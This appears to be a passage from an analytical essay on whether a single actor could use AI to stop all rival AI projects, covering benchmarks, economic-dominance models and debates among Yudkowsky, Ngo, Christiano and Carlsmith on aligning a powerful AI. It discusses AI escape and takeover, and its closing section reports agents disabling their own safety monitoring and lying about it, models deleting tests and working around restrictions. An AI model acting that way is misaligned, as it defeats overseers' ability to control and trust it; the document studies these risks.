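Mathematics is close to the ideal case, because a computer can check a finished proof and a failed attempt does no harm. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. More attempts would probably have raised that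 share, though nobody knows by how much.

A 9% success rate is excellent for a mathematician who can publish the successes and ignore the failures, but it would be useless to an actor that has to stop every one of 20 rival projects. The release also isn't a clean test of whether many copies can substitute for greater intelligence, because a model that solves problems on which human experts had failed is better than human in at least part of mathematics.

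The growth of science over the past two centuries offers some evidence of what more minds are worth, but people disagree about what it shows. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that nobody can read and act on more than a small part of what scientists now publish.

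A physicist in the same discussion thought that the easy discoveries were gone. Many laboratories could have done the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which earned a Nobel Prize, but each later experiment was much harder. The physicist also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its eighteenth-century size. That is a good reason to distrust the count, which may partly reflect how many advances people can remember and list. Copies that can read everything might solve the problem if it is mainly one of organisation, but if discoveries keep getting harder, the actor will need many more copies for each further advance.

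### Research judgement

Copies that all need the same chips have to wait for them, so choosing the right experiment can save more time than running many poor ones. *TastyBench*, another project on measuring research judgement, quotes the *AI 2027* scenario's claim that without better choices of experiment, AI research would "hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

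TasteVal tests this kind of judgement on eight AI research tasks. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, kept the same across runs, carries them out on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, while a human expert's cost $9,123, so an actor could buy about 30 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt.

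Efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The models are improving much faster at reaching an expert's result sooner than at surpassing it, which roughly suits an actor relying on speed instead of quality.

In the benchmark, the best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A thousand copies with this habit would waste a lot of computing on false improvements, unless somebody noticed and changed their instructions.

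None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the scientific literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have needed one. The tasks also involve short, clearly scored experiments, which makes them easier than most research. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be sure of this. An actor planning something as unusual as a pivotal act would have no scoring rule.

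Choosing which problems deserve attention is a separate skill, and models seem to be worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while human researchers would agree on an estimated 77% and guessing would give 50%. Disagreement isn't always an error, because humans may share prejudices that a model lacks. But if an actor used a million copies of a model to choose its strategy, the copies would mostly repeat the same doubtful judgement.

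### Where copies help

Of the five steps in stopping rival AI projects, copies help most with finding the projects, because the copies can divide the search among themselves. The main danger is that a project disguises itself in a way that fools the model, since the same disguise would fool every copy.

Copies can also help the actor reach and disable many projects at once through software. Rivals' copies matter most here, because if they are about as good, they will be looking for the same weaknesses to fix, and the actor's advantage may last only days. Copies can't destroy hardware by themselves, so an actor that needs to destroy it must have weapons, robots, or people willing to act for it.

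Copies would help much less with surviving the response. A copy running at 100 times human speed would experience a missile's ten-minute flight as almost 17 hours, which is long enough to compare every way of using the available interceptors or to draft an offer to the other side. But the extra time would not add any interceptors, and the people receiving the offer would still read it at human speed.

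Keeping rivals disabled takes years of attention. Copies of a human-level AI can supply that attention cheaply, but even a million of them can't inspect sites that a government won't let them enter.

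## Dominance through industry and computing power

An actor needs more chips and electricity to run more copies of its AI than its rivals, and a great many machines to watch or threaten the whole world. A much larger economy would supply all of these, even if the actor's AI were no more capable than anyone else's. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative and his conclusions tentative.

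### Growth that speeds up

In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, neither gains on the other. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country can then turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Bigger economies would grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation

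*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001. The first initially grows at 6% a year and the second at 4%. After 15 years, the first produces 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 and the second 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. The larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%, and it is growing at 60% a year while the other grows at 10%. The time lead stays at about eight years and four months.

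The equation can't hold for long, because it gives the larger country infinite output in less than 17 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a likely limit on AI progress. If each generation of AI needs some minimum time to produce the next, growth eventually stops accelerating and settles at a constant rate. Factories also take a minimum time to build. If growth in the example could never exceed 30% a year, the larger country's output would end up about 12 times the smaller's, and the ratio would stay there. If output could double every year, the final ratio would be more than 300. Davidson therefore says a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He thinks output could plausibly double in weeks with the best possible technology.

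### Trade, copying and precedent

Countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc may matter more than the size of a country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc, it would outgrow the United States. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output at the start.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share of world output from a quarter to about 70%. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%, close to Davidson's figure. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

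However, no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that costs every country two thirds of its output. The American share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

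This answer assumes that the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, and the leader loses two thirds of its output while the others lose one third. The leader is left with 20 and the others with about 27, so it no longer has the majority it needs to outgrow them. A leader that imports essential machinery could easily be in this position.

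The objection Davidson finds most persuasive is that others can copy the leader's technology. Copying is easier than inventing, which helps explain why Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. A company that sells robots abroad can't stop a buyer from taking one apart to copy it.

The leading country's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by having its AI direct German workers in German factories. The robots they built would be in Germany. The American government could forbid such deals to gain a larger share later, but that would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson expects this only from a very well-coordinated actor. It might be a small group that had seized power, or an alliance of democracies determined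 to outgrow authoritarian states. Such an alliance could start by extending existing export controls on chips.

Success might also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson answers that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away, and that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together. The first answer is stronger, because allied governments would still have to trust each other for decades.

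Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He deliberately does not consider whether other countries would use force to stop it from doing so.

### A small country with a six-month lead

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo says he thinks Davidson overestimates how much other countries would gain by copying the leader's products. He says the same of copying as he earlier said of leaks, that it would speed up much less than progress does. If China's economy advanced 100 times as fast as normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He adds that leaks would become rarer, because AIs would replace the employees who now talk to journalists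 or spies. He concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

Davidson replied that if AI speeds up invention 100 times, it should speed up copying about as much. He was picturing similar AIs on both sides, whereas Kokotajlo was picturing superintelligence on only one. Davidson then estimated that if AI improved as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, a six-month lead would be equivalent to having perhaps a thousand times as many researchers, each of them much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying might then be too slow. But if AI stopped improving while industry still had years of growth ahead, the followers would get equally good AI and could catch up. Kokotajlo expects AI improvement and industrial growth to overlap, so that the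 leader would own more than half of the useful industry before its rivals' AI was good enough.

His most striking example is Israel. He first imagines Israel six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, while the United States has more than ten times as much. He soon withdraws this version because the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. He then assumes instead that the United States still needs six months to reach superintelligence, which he admits is unlikely.

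Companies with rare knowledge could also slow the leader down. Davidson pointed out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the second-place AI developer instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would find a way around ASML by stealing its data, buying the company or paying its suppliers to switch sides.

These replies mostly depend on the leader's AI being far better than anyone else's. An actor whose AI is only as good as its rivals' would have to get ahead by building more.

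### Factories that build factories

With robots, a country could build much more without better AI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do the work people do but never becomes superintelligent, and that nobody invents anything new. Today a country gains little by doubling its factories, because it has no workers for the new ones. If it can build robots to do that work, it can put most of its output into more factories, power stations and robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

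Binder uses the American government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Mineral supplies wouldn't prevent this, but oil would run short. Replacing fossil fuels altogether would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

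*AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Much of the disagreement is about the premise of Binder's figure, which applies to an economy that has already automated all physical production and reinvests nearly everything, and no such economy exists.

The transition would take years, according to the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, from the same series, which uses energy production as a measure of the economy's size. A modern economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools and too little metal for rapid expansion. If it ran its equipment day and night, saved half its output and needed half a year for new construction, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Saving more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed this up, because the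 industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

A small initial investment delays the growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of national output in automated industry doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. This helps a small actor, but it also lets rivals start late and on a modest budget.

Binder notes that with annual doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. A six-month lead gives only 1.4 times the production, and a four-month lead, about what Anthropic's best model had in November 2026, gives 1.26 times. An actor only months ahead therefore needs machines that double their numbers in far less than a year, and designing those probably takes better thinking.

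Davidson reaches a similar result for a single company. Suppose it gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI chips or sabotaging its competitors. It acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts another nine months, the company has to double its stock every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion. If its stock doubled once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion. Davidson considers the company's success plausible but unlikely. He later raised his estimate somewhat, reasoning that the AI available after a rapid series of software improvements would be much more capable than the first human-level systems.

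### More chips than anyone else

Computing power grows faster than heavy industry, so an actor might dominate it sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI workers of a given quality could grow about 25-fold a year. More efficient software accounts for a factor of 10 and additional chips for a factor of 2.5.

Suppose two developers start with equal numbers of chips and the same software, and one of them then gets all the new chips. If its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, after two years it has 6.25 times as many chips as its rival and can run that many times more AI workers. But over the same two years, better software alone has increased the rival's workforce 100-fold. Cornering the chip supply would leave the rival far behind the leader but still far more capable than it was at the start. To prevent the rival's gains, the leader would also have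 to keep it from getting better software.

### The RAND model

Davidson's equation covers only total output. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how leads in AI, its use and hardware could reinforce one another. The model tracks four gaps between a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs: technology (*x*), deployment of AI across the economy (*z*), hardware (*h*) and income (*y*). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the two are equal and 4.6 means the leader has 100 times as much.

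Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in *x* = *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *β* × min(*z*, *h*)

change in *z* = *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z* + *ρx* − *τ* × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

change in *h* = *λ*<sub>h</sub>*h* + *μy*

When *λ* is negative, a gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies the leader. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is −0.14, a technology lead halves in about five years. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive, the lead grows by itself, and Sytsma counts the run as having an intelligence explosion. The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns from using AI (*β*), better AI gets wider use (*ρ*), a hardware shortage limits that use (*τ*), and income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

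A lead can therefore grow even if technology spreads freely. When there is enough hardware, this happens if

*βρ* > *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>

with both *λ*s negative. In other words, learning and wider use have to reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a leader can instead spend its extra income on more hardware, use more AI and earn still more.

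Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the two sides converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these, 96% had self-reinforcing AI progress and 4% had a loop in which the leader reinvested its income in hardware. The flywheel alone produced only two of these runs, because growing use of AI usually ran into a hardware shortage.

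These frequencies partly reflect how Sytsma chose the values. He drew *λ*<sub>x</sub> uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62.5% of runs. A positive value always makes the gap grow in this model, so at most about 37.5% of runs could have converged, however fast the other gaps closed. The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a guess that the leader keeps a quarter of any speed-up in software progress after others have copied what they can.

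In the published totals, about 78% of the runs with a positive *λ*<sub>x</sub> reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Assuming only a 10% chance of self-reinforcing progress would lower the overall chance of a hundredfold gap from 50% to roughly 13%. The comparison between the two kinds of run is more informative than the overall frequency, which depends on this assumption.

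Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond. In the extreme runs, he let it act when the leader became five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures against the leader's supply chains and construction of new infrastructure.

| Strength of denial | Hundredfold gap averted, no explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, with explosion |
|---|---|---|
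| Weak | 30% | 3% |
| Medium | 68% | 6% |
| Strong | 93% | 12% |

A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective. Even at full strength, it averted 19% of the gaps without an explosion and less than 1% with one.

The 93% comes from only about 80 runs, and it assumes that the follower can carry out strong denial. That policy cuts the leader's learning from use and its reinvestment in hardware by 30% each, among other effects. The model doesn't include a way for a country with a fifth of the leader's income to achieve this, though one that controlled something like TSMC or ASML might manage it. Without such control, the table shows only how much denial would help if it worked.

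### What limited AI permits

Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases give the AI roughly human productivity. Both start with the same six-month head start, but they end very differently.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which a technology lead fades (*λ*<sub>x</sub>) | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Learning from use (*β*) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Effect of better AI on its use (*ρ*) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
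| Hardware bottleneck (*τ*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reinvestment in hardware (*μ*) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Result | The follower soon catches up | The leader pulls far ahead |

In the scaling-wall case, *βρ* is 0.005 and *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub> is 0.0625, so the follower catches up faster than the leader can reinforce its advantage. In the flywheel case, the values are 0.81 and 0.04, and the leader's income advantage becomes comparable to that in Sytsma's intelligence-explosion case. AI that is no more productive than a person could therefore produce economic dominance if the leader learns a great deal from using it and can act on those lessons.

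The second case requires values for *β* and *ρ* close to the top of ranges that Sytsma chose without any historical evidence. "Near-human" limits only how much work each AI does compared with a person. The leader's general technology, which makes every worker and machine more productive, can still improve without limit relative to the follower's. If technology levelled off too, the follower would eventually catch up in output per machine, and the leader could stay ahead only by having more machines and more energy.

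Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by capturing energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would be far richer than everyone else, even if they all had the same technology. But if each country took a share of the solar system in proportion to its economy, the leader's share would stay the same. It would grow only if the first country to arrive could keep the others out. Davidson leaves open whether it could, and doubts that the others would let this happen if they expected the winner to dominate them completely.

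### Using a larger economy to stop rivals

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage doesn't imply an ability to compel others by force. North Korea built nuclear weapons with an economy less than a hundredth the size of the American one. A hundredfold income gap might likewise fail to stop a determined government from building a dangerous AI, especially if the amount of computing power needed keeps falling.

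A rival can also grow richer while falling behind. In the example with starting outputs of 60 and 40, the smaller country's output rises from 40 to 100 in 15 years, even as its share of the total falls to 14%. It can then afford more chips, engineers and electricity than it could at the start.

The leader could still use its wealth to buy most of the world's new chips or pay rivals to accept inspections. With an output of 600, it could offer the smaller country a tenth of that every year, equal to 60% of the smaller country's own output. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and to need few soldiers. Given enough years, it might build the satellites and interceptors needed against another country's nuclear forces. Until then, a second-strike force would protect a rival regardless of its wealth.

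Time is the bigger obstacle. Even in Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and it took longer in the runs without one. The leading AI developers are only months apart, so rivals would have years to build dangerous systems. The actor would have to hold them back until then by agreement or sabotage. If it could do that, it would have performed most of the pivotal act before its economy became dominant.

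Rivals could also use the time to respond. They could refuse to sell the leader minerals and machines, tax the factories it builds on their territory, or form a trading bloc against it. In Sytsma's model, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in explosion runs if the follower starts early enough, twice as many as if it waits until the gap is fivefold. A government that noticed a growing gap would therefore have good reason to act while the gap was still small, and to consider force if trade restrictions failed.

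They could also build automated industries themselves. Binder expects such industries to spread because almost any country could host one, and a country that refused would fall behind. The leader in AI might not lead in industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance. China already has a very large manufacturing base, and could use a slightly older AI in more factories than an American developer could reach.

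## Whether an AI strong enough for the act can be reliably aligned

More copies, a longer time lead or a larger economy will help an actor only if its AI does what the actor wants. An AI that can shut down every rival project could probably also overpower the people who built it. The actor therefore needs a system that is strong enough for the act and still reliable at that strength.

Let *P* be the least capability at which an AI could carry out a given act, and *R* the greatest capability at which its developers can rely on it. A safe window exists only if

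*P* ≤ *R*

and an actor can use the window only while its best AI is between the two. If capability grows by *g* points a year, the window stays open for (*R* − *P*) / *g* years. Suppose the thresholds are 7 points apart and capability grows by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI's index has been doing. The actor would then have six months to realise that it was in the window, prepare the act and carry it out.

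The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a similar "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to greatly improve how humanity handles AI risk but, given people's precautions, have no way to disempower humanity. Beyond it is a "spicy zone", where AIs could take over and people depend on them choosing not to. *R* could be in either zone, but in the spicy zone developers need good reasons to trust the AI's motives. Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists, or that developers would stay in it long enough to benefit.

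The threshold *P* rises when rivals improve their defences, and the threshold *R* rises when researchers find better ways to train and supervise AI. *R* also depends on who is in charge. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that a company that did everything right might be able to safely use a much more capable AI than it would manage in practice.

### Why one scale misleads

The same commenter accepts a single capability scale only as a simplification. Real systems have uneven abilities. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says the best models of early 2025 ranged from middle-school to graduate level, depending on the subject.

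Suppose an act needs an engineering ability of 8, and developers can rely on the AI as long as its ability to manipulate people is no higher than 5. If training raises manipulation three quarters as fast as engineering, an AI good enough for the act has reached 6 in manipulation, so there is no window in which it is both capable enough and reliable. If training raises manipulation only half as fast, the AI has reached 4 and the window exists. Developers couldn't distinguish these cases from a single score for overall capability. Whether a window exists also depends on the act, since one that worked by persuasion would need a lot of the manipulation ability that makes the AI hard to rely on.

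### The argument against weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thinks *R* is currently below *P* for every act anybody has named. In a 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that an AI could perform while still weak enough to be "passively safe" and that would keep any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He concludes that somebody has to align an AI strong enough to be dangerous. Critch, who quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that no such act exists but concludes that no single actor should attempt a pivotal act.

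He argues that stopping all rivals takes great power, and that an AI with that much power would be strong enough to do harm. Its alignment must therefore carry over from safe training to a dangerous task, and in his view there will be no second try if it doesn't.

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated much of this with Yudkowsky in writing, taking the more optimistic side. Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years when only a few actors would have AGI. One of them would have to use that time to do something people couldn't do by themselves. He thought this would take an AI noticeably better than humans at engineering molecular machines. The only decisive use he could think of for a mind "just barely smarter than a human" was building a friendly AI, and it could only do that safely if it was already aligned.

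Ngo suggested two milder acts. An AI could help monitor every potential AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fear of cheating. Or it could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten world leaders into slowing progress. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to remain effective once the know-how had spread. He classed sufficiently compelling arguments as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst field for trying to align an AI.

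His reply about monitoring has held up fairly well, since a hidden project needs less and less hardware. His reply about persuasion is too hasty. If researchers can show a minister an AI deceiving its makers, and can repeat the experiment on request, they don't need to exploit the minister's weaknesses. But developers would have to train an AI for this work carefully, because rewarding it for alarming its audience would reward manipulation along with honest evidence.

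### Why people haven't done it already

When someone proposes a mild act, Yudkowsky asks why people haven't already done it if it needs so little intelligence. This is a useful test, but people leave things undone for many reasons besides lack of intelligence.

The LessWrong user lc (2026), in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, gives an example from computer security. In April 2026, AI models could quickly read a program's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases, and lc would have understood practically everything they did if they had explained it. A million AI inspectors reading every shipping record would be similar, because a person could do any single step even though no government could hire that many people. Political obstacles can also shrink, and Ngo expected people to take AGI much more seriously by the time such an AI existed.

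But rivals can also run a million copies of their own AI and use them to hide. Work that people could do but would find tedious may therefore be enough to supervise a willing country, but not to defeat an unwilling one whose AI is about as good. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for acts that require defeating an unwilling country, which include most versions of shutting down every other project by force.

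### Capability without ambition

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can invent machines to destroy chips can probably also invent machines to kill people. He compares an AI's skills to driving, where any method that drives red cars well will also drive blue ones, even if the developers only wanted red. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that abilities overlap but disagreed about how much.

Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and competition, hardly at all for science, so it should be easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might also lose track of what it was doing after a week. That limit has since weakened, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face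 in July 2026 kept working on joint projects for several days.

Ngo also proposed an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but thought the danger lay in the powerful search for plans that work. One added command could make such a system carry out its own plans. Ngo hoped that training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators.

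Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought a system that only produced machine-checkable proofs might become superhuman without becoming nearly as dangerous, and he would have switched to that research at once if a proof could save the world. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which supports Ngo's expectation that mathematical ability could go far beyond the human level before an AI took over. But the proof came from Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes software and works as an agent, so it doesn't show that developers can build a system with that mathematical ability but without the other abilities.

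The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are the closest thing so far to pure mathematics with strategic uses. But someone would still have to turn the mathematics into an attack on every rival, and at least two companies have made such discoveries.

### Task-limited AI and narrow tools

One way to raise *R* is to give an AI less to decide. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls this a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can ask its users what they mean before and during a task if it notices that an order is ambiguous.

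Yudkowsky argues in *Minimality principle* (2017) that the first AGI should carry out whichever sufficient plan needs the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan seems to involve fewer risky physical actions. This is why, when Ngo suggested having an AI speed up alignment research, Yudkowsky considered that more dangerous than having it design self-replicating machines. An AI doing alignment research would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, while he hoped one designing machines could do without both. He expected any workable solution to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects its task didn't require.

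This approach suits the parts of a pivotal act that have a natural end, such as designing a machine or searching a set of satellite images. It suits open-ended work like keeping rivals disabled for years less well, although an actor could break that work into weekly orders. Surviving the response to the act requires predicting what frightened governments will do, which is hard for an AI whose makers have kept it ignorant of people. The actor's human staff would have to handle that part, and they would work only at human speed.

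Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, goes further and replaces the single general agent with many AI services, each doing a particular job. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Yudkowsky and several others hold the opposite view, that developers can't securely weaken an AGI in one field without ruining it altogether. Yudkowsky did allow for an exception. A successor to DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2 might safely design molecular machines if that task were no different in kind from predicting the shapes of proteins, but he didn't think it was.

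Current training methods provide some evidence. lc points out that companies spend billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular fields, and that a model improves much faster in the field it practises than in others. A critic replied that developers can't push a model far beyond the general frontier in one field alone, and that models trained as software engineers also become good lawyers. Another participant leaned towards lc's view because OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, showed less spillover into other fields than had seemed possible. In the example with engineering and manipulation, they disagree about whether manipulation improves half or three quarters as fast as engineering. The companies have probably measured this but publish little about it.

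Selective training can't help much if the act and the danger depend on the same skill. An AI that can break into every rival's systems could probably also escape from its developer's. The developer has some advantages over the rivals, since it can study the AI's internal workings and keep it on isolated computers. But the developer has to connect the AI to the outside world to carry out the act.

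### From safe training to a dangerous task

Developers can't let an AI try to take over the world and then correct it, so they have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Yudkowsky thinks it probably won't, because a much more intelligent system has options that its weaker predecessors didn't have.

Paul Christiano (2022) argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence increases gradually, rather than in one great leap, and can build large projects out of many smaller tasks with quick feedback. lc thinks this describes the training of 2026 well. The methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because each set of methods only has to work until the next model, which can help improve them.

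Small steps can add up to a large risk. If each of 20 upgrades had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 33%. Danger can also jump even when capability grows steadily. A commenter under lc's post imagined a series of models that seemed harmless, then a model that was no larger a step than the others but faked its test results and tampered with the training of its successors.

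Gradual progress also doesn't determine whether an AI becomes capable of the act before it becomes dangerous. If it becomes dangerous first, developers will get plenty of warning but no period when the AI is capable of the act and still safe to use. To show that such a period exists, somebody has to name an act and give reasons to think an AI could perform it before becoming unreliable.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argues that they can learn beforehand by studying small versions of the problem, such as an AI that behaves well only to deceive its supervisors. Such experiments can make success more likely, but they can't exactly reproduce a pivotal act, in which the AI would have real power over the rest of the world for the first time.

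People could also check the AI's plan before allowing it to act. Christiano notes that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. Yudkowsky replies that an AI whose plans people can fully understand is much weaker than they are in that field. Both can be right, because the checkers may need only to rule out disasters, not to understand the whole plan. But one of lc's commenters thinks it could take people months or years to understand a design for chip-destroying machines well enough to be sure the machines would attack nothing else. If the actor is only four months ahead of its rivals, a six-month review would use up its whole lead, so a careful actor would have little use for the AI even if it were reliable.

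### Weaker AIs that help align stronger ones

Carlsmith puts most of his hope in using AI to raise *R*. He describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and one in which AI that people can safely use helps them make the next system safe. The second loop has to keep up with the first, or people have to slow the first down.

*R* doesn't always have to rise as fast as capability. Suppose today's best AI has a capability of 100, developers can rely on AIs up to an *R* of 110, and the act needs 130. If capability grows by 20 points a year, it will reach 130 in a year and a half. For a window to exist by then, *R* must rise by 20 points, or about 13 points a year. If AI triples the pace of capability research, capability will reach 130 in only half a year, and *R* will have to rise by 40 points a year.

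Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Carlsmith is less sure, and lists several ways this could fail. People may be unable to judge whether the AI's alignment work is good. A power-seeking AI may sabotage that work while helping with everything else. An AI capable enough to help may already be able to take over. AI may also gain the skills to build stronger AI before it gains those needed for alignment research.

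The evidence on this last worry is mixed. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 was much worse than human researchers at predicting which AI safety proposals experts would prefer. But a participant in the discussion of lc's post argued that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated capability research, partly because it needs less computing power. The reply was that these results are not typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Progress on well-defined safety problems may raise *R* somewhat for current systems without raising it to *P*.

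### How reliable the models of 2026 are

lc found the models of spring 2026 encouragingly obedient. They accepted changes to their instructions in the middle of a job, and the classic stories of an AI resisting correction were not coming true in ordinary use. One commenter noted that models also cheated less often than before by deleting the tests their code was supposed to pass. Another replied to lc that Claude gets annoyed when people interrupt it.

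Later reports are less reassuring. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

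Anthropic disclosed similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

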